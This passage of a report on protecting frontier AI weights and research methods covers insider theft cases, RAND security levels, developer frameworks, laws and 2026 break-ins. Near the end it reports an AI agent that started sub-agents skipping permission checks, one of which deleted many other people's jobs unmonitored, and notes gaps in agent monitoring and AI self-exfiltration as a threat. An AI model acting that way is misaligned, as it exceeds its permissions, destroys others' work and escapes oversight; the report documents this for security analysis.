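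In late December, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up. In his slides, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Google then searched his upload history and found the earlier files, 19 months after he took the first ones. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

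In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The judge threw them out in August for lack of evidence but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had offered no evidence at trial that Ding passed the files to anyone.

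On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

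Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went undetected for 19 months at a company with a large security staff, which is worrying for other developers. An insider with professional training wouldn't have advertised the stolen technology on a stage, as this one did.

### Controls on people, and how Ding's case tests them

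*Vetting* means checking someone's identity, work history, references, finances and outside ties. It is most useful against a person who takes the job to spy, especially under a false history. Ding would probably have passed, because his earlier career in the US chip industry was real and he had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Repeating the checks would help with people whose circumstances change, if they disclose the change or it leaves a trace. Ding did not tell Google about either of the Chinese companies he worked with.

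*Need-to-know compartments* limit people to the information their work requires. In the earlier example of a developer with 500 staff and five projects, if each person has a one in 1,000 chance of being a recruited insider, flat access gives a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, that at least one recruit can open a given project. Limiting the project to 108 people reduces this to 10%, and limiting it to 20 people reduces it to 2%. The real benefit is smaller because a state doesn't recruit at random and will look for someone among the 20.

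Compartments limited Ding a little. In his last days at Google, he tried to open a number of internal documents and was denied access to some of them. But compartments could not have kept him from the designs he worked on.

*Two-party control* requires a second person's approval for a sensitive action, such as exporting a checkpoint or changing training code. If each person has the same one in 1,000 chance of being a recruit, a project with 108 people has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least two recruits, compared with 10% for at least one. A related rule, *two-person integrity*, forbids anyone to be alone with the protected equipment.

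These figures depend on the second person paying attention and feeling free to refuse. The employee who scanned Ding's badge was his intern. She told the court that he had not said why he was going to China, and that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google told staff to return to the office. Someone who does that favour for a supervisor may also approve the supervisor's file transfer. The approver should therefore understand the request and shouldn't report to the person who makes it. Even then, two-party control works only where a system can block an action until someone agrees, so it can't stop an employee from remembering a document they are allowed to read.

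*Time-limited access*, like the temporary roles Google gives its engineers, expires unless the person renews it. A recruited insider then has to keep asking for access and giving reasons, which leaves a record. Time limits help less when someone needs the material every day, as Ding did.

*Monitoring* had the most obvious failures in Ding's case. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems fair about the closed case, because Google had kept the logs and found the earlier uploads quickly when it finally searched them. The investigator could have found them three weeks sooner. The criticism seems too harsh about the pasted notes, which would have been hard to recognise among millions of transfers. Any confirmed upload to a personal account should prompt a search of that person's whole history. A developer can also block such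 uploads from work laptops altogether, which is more dependable than detecting the bad ones.

*Rules after leaving* combine legal promises with practical steps, and the practical steps are easier to enforce. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that a bug let a former engineer keep access to confidential material on Apple's servers for weeks after he left (Ars Technica, *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports a further allegation that he failed to return at least one work laptop. Whether or not Apple proves its claims, a developer should test that a leaver's credentials have stopped working.

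A company can't take back what a departing employee remembers. When a Chinese company's chairman asked Ding whether he could tell its engineers about Google's internal library, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once someone had left the job. He wasn't quite right about the law, since a memorized trade secret can still be a trade secret, but a former employer will rarely find out what someone said in a meeting.

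### Tents at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security, partly in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek. It described *information tenting*, which limits each sensitive project to a named group. The practice began before 2025. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model under the codename Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office.

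OpenAI also reportedly moved some proprietary technology to offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections. The tents are the most relevant measure for research secrets because they govern conversations as well as files. They depend on staff to enforce them, since software can't stop colleagues from talking to each other. The newspaper reported that the strictness made some teams' work difficult.

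### The five tiers written for SL5

The draft SL5 Standard sorts staff into five *sensitivity levels*, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access they have to the protected models and critical infrastructure. A separate framework document contains the detailed rules. Thiergart and colleagues summarise how the requirements grow:

| | At the lowest level | At the highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
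| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of their use of compartmented systems |
| Obligations | A standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for those with custody of protected assets, and restrictions after leaving |
| Entry to rooms with protected systems | Only with an escort | Without an escort at SenL-5, but never alone |

Two people must also authorise critical operations on the protected models. The draft counts AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network as another kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

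Thiergart and colleagues call the framework the strongest feasible private approximation of government security clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. One of the three main questions they leave open is whether private vetting can suffice for SL5. They suggest that developers may need classified government contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal authority.

The doubt is well founded, because a company can call a candidate's referees but can't check intelligence files to see whether one of them works for a foreign service. Independence is also a problem. The draft adapts government rules for secure buildings and has the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, certify that a building complies, even though that official works for a company that may be racing its competitors.

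Vetting also has to start early. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that waited for that decision before interviewing hundreds of researchers and their references would probably miss the deadline, or have to run its most sensitive projects without some of the people who built them.

### Why research methods are harder to guard than weights

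Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, improve the main training run. Others improve a model after that run or make a finished model cheaper to operate.

Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A thief who obtained a year's improvements could therefore, in principle, reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power.

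A research method may lack the size and fixed location that make weights easier to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four things that affect how hard a method is to protect:

- its size and complexity, since anyone can memorize a short idea but not tens of thousands of lines of code;
- how many people need to know it to do their jobs;
- where it is recorded, whether in code, documents, slides or only in people's heads;
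- how much outsiders can infer from the product.

Researchers found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer, for example, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models, yet it is compact enough to explain in a conversation. A training recipe may also exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so securing one leaves the other two exposed.

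Many methods lose their value quickly, because another laboratory will discover the same thing or something better. A developer can't keep everything secret, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest protection for methods that competitors are unlikely to find soon and that outsiders can't infer from the product.

#### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign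 government.

The outside hacker succeeded because insiders had written their ideas down somewhere less protected than the models. Researchers need somewhere to discuss half-finished work, and a ban would only push these discussions onto private phones. A developer can instead give each project its own channels, delete old messages on a schedule, and protect the chat system as carefully as its code.

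#### The October 2026 arrest

On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. He pleaded not guilty in November. The single count carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal.

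Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), the complaint also alleges that cameras recorded him near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

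The case has not come to trial, and it is unclear whether any state was involved. Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). His lawyer later wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation might not be complete. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

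A recorder that stores sound until someone collects it sends nothing over the network, so no egress limit or traffic monitor would detect it. People have to inspect rooms to find one. Developers can also disable unused USB ports in meeting rooms and stop letting every employee see who is meeting where.

### RAND's five levels for research secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal research methods and define five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5. These cover the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights. Each level requires protecting the weights as well, because a thief can work out some methods from a stolen model.

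ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and supplier checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could reach ISL3 and still look like a normal company.

ISL4 and ISL5 would change how researchers live and work. They involve isolated, shielded facilities for each compartment, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. As with SL5, some of this may be impossible without government help. The restrictions are broader than those for model weights at the same level, because a developer can secure a file without controlling whom its staff talk to.

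To set the levels, RAND asked the experts which attack routes were feasible and which a developer could counter, then looked at the gaps between the two. The gaps that stood out involved human routes and weaknesses in the defender's own procedures, which technical controls can't fix alone. The ratings were yes-or-no and came from only 20 experts, so they are a reasonable guide to where a developer is weak but don't measure how weak it is. The levels also don't rank the measures within each level or specify which methods deserve protection.

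### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research because they prevent useful conversations as well as leaks. The example developer's 490 researchers form about 120,000 possible pairs. Dividing them into five equal, closed projects cuts the number of pairs who can discuss their work freely by 80%, to about 24,000. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to discuss, but nobody can identify in advance the few who would have solved each other's problems.

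Secrecy also means fewer people can notice that a project is unsafe or badly run. A developer could let a safety team see inside every compartment, but those reviewers would then be like the platform administrators, who can access everything and are the most valuable people for a state to recruit. Assigning different reviewers to each compartment avoids this, but none of them would see problems that span several projects.

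Security rules can discourage criticism more directly. After the forum breach, the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, alleging that he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. Outsiders can't tell who was right, but his colleagues may have concluded that raising concerns was risky. Developers that tighten confidentiality rules should state plainly which complaints staff may take to the board, regulators and the police.

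Suspicion can also fall on staff because of where they were born. Under the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ended in 2022, prosecutors brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised the prosecutions. Ding's trial raised the issue again, and prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime.

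States put pressure on people through relatives at home, so a developer can't ignore foreign ties. But ties are poor evidence of spying, because many innocent employees have a relative who works for a government. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors pointed out that a Saudi military official had booked flights for the engineer's wife and child. The defence answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law.

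Developers that excluded people by nationality would lose many good researchers and give those who stayed a reason for resentment. They would also miss anyone of an accepted nationality whom a foreign state had recruited. Rules based on access and behaviour are fairer and probably work better. Google, for example, limits the network access of any employee who travels to China, North Korea or Iran, whatever their nationality. That rule would have applied to Ding in December 2023 if Google had reliably detected where his laptop was.

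## What frontier developers do now, and how outsiders rate it

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders, or nation-states with zero-day exploits. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Most developers' public promises are consistent with this, since they concern criminals and rival companies, and some don't name an attacker at all.

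### Which attackers each developer promises to stop

Developers make these promises in *safety frameworks*, policies that call for stronger protection as models become more dangerous. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Anthropic protects its more capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (*ASL-3*) standard, which differs from RAND's SL3.

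| Developer | Attackers it aims to stop | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025–2026) | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, and insiders who can't get access to the weights | States that target the company, and insiders who can get access |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | None named; it lists practices such as layered defences and limited access | How strong an attacker these practices should stop |
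| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those covered by RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and by SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research | Whether it will apply these levels if competitors don't |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers in general | For the most dangerous models, anything that isn't technically feasible and commercially practical |
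| xAI (August 2025) | A motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | States |

Google DeepMind's framework is the most useful of these to an outsider, because RAND has published what each security level requires. But the framework presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and SL4 applies only once a model can automate AI research. xAI's promise is clear but narrow. Meta's promise would be hard to break, because Meta can decide for itself what is commercially practical. OpenAI could follow every practice on its list and still have its weights stolen by an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had planned for.

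Anthropic publishes the most detail, but its policy has become less specific. Earlier editions listed required controls, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) calls "overly rigid". The older standard also expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2% in May 2025, so outsiders could at least see that it had barely met its target. Anthropic now publishes its plans for further improvement in a roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

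The frameworks barely cover offices and staff, where some developers have gone further than their written promises suggest. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Constantin. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and set different access rules for its public and private meeting rooms. It hired an FBI veteran as head of corporate security in August 2025, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff for "internal risk". It told investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so.

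These measures address attacks that go through people, which the frameworks mostly neglect, but they are easier to announce than to evaluate. A turnstile stops a visitor from wandering in, but it would not have stopped an employee from hiding a recorder in a meeting room if they were allowed through.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's February report lists ten "notable" controls on its model weights.

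| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive environments |
| Two-party access | Makes a second employee approve each request for access to the weights |
| Approved software only | Stops employees' devices from running anything else |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat false login pages |
| Approved devices only | Keep other computers from logging in to systems that hold weights |
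| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from saving weights outside protected storage |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud users log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive requests from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

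Half of these controls protect employees' laptops and logins. This emphasis is sensible because Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft by guessing a password. The network source rules are especially useful because they stop a stolen credential from working on the thief's own computer. An intruder can still use the credential from inside the approved network, for example by taking over an employee's machine.

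The laptop and login controls do much less against an employee who has permission to use the weights. For that threat, Anthropic has to rely on the second approver, storage restrictions, egress limits and monitoring. Its two-party system requires a reason for each request, and access expires automatically.

The list does not include encryption of the weights while a model is running, which RAND expects at SL4. The list isn't complete, so Anthropic may still use it somewhere. The approved-software rule covers only employees' devices, whereas Google's Binary Authorization checks the programs that run in its data centres. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic also requires signed changes and extra reviews, and it uses Claude to help check routine changes. Claude's checks could keep human reviewers from approving changes they haven't read, provided they still read the important ones.

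Anthropic strengthened several controls after February. It says that by early April its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It has since reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and it records more of what happens on each host. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

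The default block is probably the most important of these changes for protecting the weights, because someone now has to request and justify each route out. It also suggests that some clusters still allowed outgoing traffic by default almost a year after Anthropic announced its egress limits. Those limits may have capped the traffic, which would have left open the routes that a block closes.

### What the 2026 risk reports exclude

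The February report says ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or nation-states with capabilities such as new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic says stopping them would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

Anthropic counts insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An angry researcher with no training in espionage is therefore outside the scope of ASL-3 if they can ask to use the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee who already has access, so ASL-3 covers fewer insider threats than SL3, though some of Anthropic's controls would make theft by such insiders harder.

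Anthropic is less clear about states that attack many companies without singling out Anthropic. In May 2025 it counted these untargeted attacks as in scope. One appendix of the February report still excludes only state programmes that specifically target the company, but another appendix says ASL-3 covers "non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders". The difference may matter little in practice, because untargeted state attacks often use the same methods as criminal ones.

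The August report is 186 pages long. Anthropic published it on 14 August and it covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger found the same ten controls and the same exclusions in it. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a control's weaknesses would help attackers, but outsiders know only that most of the controls have caveats, not whether those caveats are trivial.

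Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. And as developers check customers' identities and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without its safeguards. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore protect its weights better at the same time.

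Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its failures as well as its controls. In April 2026 it reported that it had made errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It considered the errors tolerable for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

But a company can report only the failures it has noticed. For eleven months, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. These filters protect against misuse rather than theft, but a security control can fail in the same way, and a company that checks only its alerts would not notice.

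Outside review could catch more of these failures. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report. The trust had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Some employees of the cloud providers that Anthropic rents from may be able to reach the machines that hold its weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the forum post mentioned earlier, argues that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy, in which it promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The post includes teams at the cloud providers in that category and argues that Anthropic is unlikely to be able to stop a company that controls the hardware.

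The argument in Anthropic's favor is that these employees are sophisticated insiders because they have lasting access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 excludes such insiders, so on that reading Anthropic never promised to stop them.

The wording of the 2025 policy supports the post's argument. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope and defines basic and sophisticated insiders in a note to that phrase, but a technician at Amazon is not an internal employee of Anthropic. The February 2026 report refers simply to insiders with persistent access to systems that process model weights, which could include that technician. This wording gives Anthropic a better defence, though it still doesn't mention cloud providers' staff.

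It also matters who is behind the theft. If a provider's managers ordered it, that would be ordinary corporate espionage, and calling the company an insider would stretch the meaning of the word. The provider would also risk lawsuits and losing a very large customer. If a foreign state recruited one of the provider's technicians, the attack would be out of scope on either reading, because ASL-3 excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The second case matters more for defence against states, and settling the argument over the policy would not make the weights any safer from it.

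Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protection against insider threats, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. These controls can make a rogue technician's work much harder, but they are weaker against the provider itself, which operates them and keeps many of the logs. Anthropic could end the argument over its promise by stating whether cloud staff are in scope, and could reduce the underlying risk by using confidential computing.

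### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

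Under the Code, a developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code does not explicitly require protection against states, but a developer that hires people from the CIA because of foreign spies would have difficulty arguing that it doesn't expect state attackers.

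The Code also says developers should protect unreleased weights by keeping a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and using confidential computing where appropriate. The register may be the most useful of these measures, because a developer that doesn't know where its copies are can't protect all of them or calculate the combined outgoing bandwidth of the systems that hold them.

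Anthropic's policy doesn't cover threats from insiders with access to the weights, so it seems narrower than the Code's security goal. Anthropic may still comply with the Code, because it says it uses separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond the policy. Outsiders would have to see those documents to judge whether it complies.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. CMS, a law firm, also says the Act's reach is uncertain, because it applies to models sold in the EU or whose output people use there, and a developer might block a model from Europe altogether. This is a significant gap for security, because the model most worth stealing may be one that nobody outside the company can use. In August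 Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and would remain internal.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This covers sabotage as well as theft. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by honestly describing weak security. It would still have to follow what it published or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

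The two sets of rules differ most after a theft. The EU Code calls for a first report within five days when someone takes a model's weights. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A state that copied a model and used it for research might never trigger the law's reporting duty, even if the developer found out. California could fix this by making the theft itself reportable, as Anthropic's proposed framework would.

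### How outsiders rate the developers

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal's account of the story attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes notes that the rating applies to the companies rather than any particular model.

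Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, was more definite, telling the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. An earlier commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put frontier developers in general at roughly the same level. This agreement is only modest evidence, because the judgements may rest on the same few public documents.

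Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to their precision, because RAND could not see from outside whether a control works on every machine or only on most of them. But the missing information could lower the rating as easily as raise it. Anthropic knows of caveats on six of its ten controls that RAND may not have seen.

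Anthropic's own reports also support the main conclusion. Anthropic says it can't yet stop the state attackers SL4 is meant to stop, and its standard doesn't cover some of the insiders SL3 is meant to stop. The objection therefore mostly affects whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it, and much less whether it could keep out a determined state.

A single level also doesn't show where a company is weak. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company with some SL4 measures can still fall short of SL3 because it neglects one requirement. Two companies "just below" SL3 could have entirely different weaknesses. A list of the requirements each company fails would be more useful to its security staff and regulators, although publishing the list would also help attackers.

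Rosen told the newspaper that better protection would require isolated systems, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These changes could slow the companies' research. She also wanted the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further, saying the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more".

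Neuberger has the better argument on incentives. If only one developer isolates its research network, it loses time while its competitors continue at full speed, whereas a legal requirement would slow them all. But a legal requirement can't supply the information Rosen is asking for. To stop a foreign intelligence service, a company also needs to know what that service is doing, and often only a government can tell it.

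SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well companies' published frameworks identify and manage risks of all kinds. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind's security promises are much more specific. The scores are a reasonable criticism of how the companies plan for risk, but they don't show whose weights would be easiest to steal.

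In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but didn't rank them. They found little evidence about how well most risk-management measures work in practice. Outsiders can compare written policies quite easily, but they can't tell whether the controls work unless someone tries to get past them.

### Break-ins as partial tests

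Contractors, security researchers and an AI agent got past some of these defences in 2026. Each incident tested a layer that a state might also have to get through, but none shows how secure the weights would be against a state, because the intruders did not have a state's time, money or recruits.

#### Contractors and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was releasing only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day the limited release began.

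The controls on suppliers' access to a running model failed in this incident. The contractors could query Mythos Preview, but they did not reach its weights or any customer's data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but was slow to detect it. Detection that slow would also undermine an egress limit.

Anthropic could reduce this risk by giving each supplier a key that works only on the models that supplier needs. If the labelling companies had no need for Mythos Preview, the contractors could not have used such a key to reach the model, however they obtained the key.

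#### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a security start-up, announced in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research.

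The two sides disagree mainly about how serious the intrusion was, and both may be partly right. The incident tested the security of suppliers' software and the company's office systems. If Anthropic's account is complete, the network segmentation between the office systems and the weights worked as intended, or at least the agents did not get past it before the intrusion ended.

But salary records and internal messages can help a state find an employee with money problems or a grievance, and work out who has access to which project. A state could use an intrusion like Cathedral's to prepare for recruiting an insider, and insiders with access to the weights are among the attackers that ASL-3 excludes from its scope.

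#### Three researchers and OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar experience. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into the company using Claude. The break-in tested OpenAI's outer defences, and the three researchers are far closer to RAND's lower classes of attacker than to a state.

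Malicious attackers also have help from AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases in which people misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that the greater danger is that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer people at every stage of an operation, rather than that it finds new exploits. A developer's protection can therefore become less adequate even if none of its controls weaken.

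#### An agent that deleted other people's jobs

Anthropic also found a gap itself, after an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because neither its logs nor its monitoring covered these agents.

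This tested both the permissions on the cluster and the monitoring of agents. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring of agents still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters. Coverage also varies widely between types of traffic, and the main monitor samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic.

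An evaluator from the research organisation METR spent three weeks earlier in the year trying to get past the monitoring, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This tests the monitoring better than waiting for an accident, because the evaluator can keep looking after finding the first flaw. Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because people's jobs disappeared. An intruder who used the same gap to read a checkpoint would not have left such an obvious sign.

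## What protection can and cannot do against a determined state

Some security specialists believe that even very expensive security can only delay the theft of a developer's weights by a state that really wants them. They argue that a top intelligence service can find a flaw in any complex system, and that AI developers run large systems that change every day. The service also needs to succeed only once, because nobody can recall a copied model.

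The public record doesn't settle whether protection works against a determined state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, apparently not counting the leaks from Meta and Mistral. But a spy service has no reason to announce a theft, and a lab may not notice one, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

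### Testing the argument

The claim about flaws is well supported for ordinary systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million. They also cite an average of 6.9 years between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and someone else disclosing it. RAND doesn't think off-the-shelf products and standard practice can currently protect an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state.

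Even the richest states have limited money and staff. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to figures RAND cites. A state that commits one of its few top-priority operations to an AI developer has to give up another target, and each use of a zero-day risks revealing it. These limits do little to protect the developer with the best model, which is an obvious choice for such an operation, but they help the developer in fifth place more.

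The claim about large, fast-changing systems is true of a company as a whole. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, notes that a leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines. But a thief has to get through the code between the outside world and the weights, and a developer can make that part small. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He meant that such an attacker will find a bug in whatever code is exposed, so the defender should expose less of it.

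Suppose one serious flaw survives review in every 100,000 lines of code. A system of 10 million lines then has about 100 flaws, and fixing 90 of them still leaves about 10 for an attacker to use. An enclave of 50,000 lines has an average of 0.5 flaws and about a 60% chance of having none. Nobody runs frontier training on so little code today, because the operating system, drivers and firmware alone are far larger. An enclave that only runs a finished model could come closer to that size.

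One successful break-in is not enough to steal a model's weights. The attacker still has to reach the enclave, read the weights and send them out, and may have to stay undetected for days if egress is limited. If a theft takes five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance at each, the theft succeeds 33% of the time. RAND's SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security. An attacker with a 50% chance of passing each layer would get through all eight only 0.4% of the time.

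That last figure is too optimistic to rely on, because real layers of defence are seldom independent. One administrator's account or one tampered chip may get an attacker past several at once. RAND also warns that better software can't make up for weak physical security, since a thief can choose either route. The argument shows only that no defence is certain, and a developer can still change how likely theft is.

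### RAND's estimates by route and attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates how often a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed with each of 38 methods. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, 3 means 40% to 60%, 4 means 60% to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

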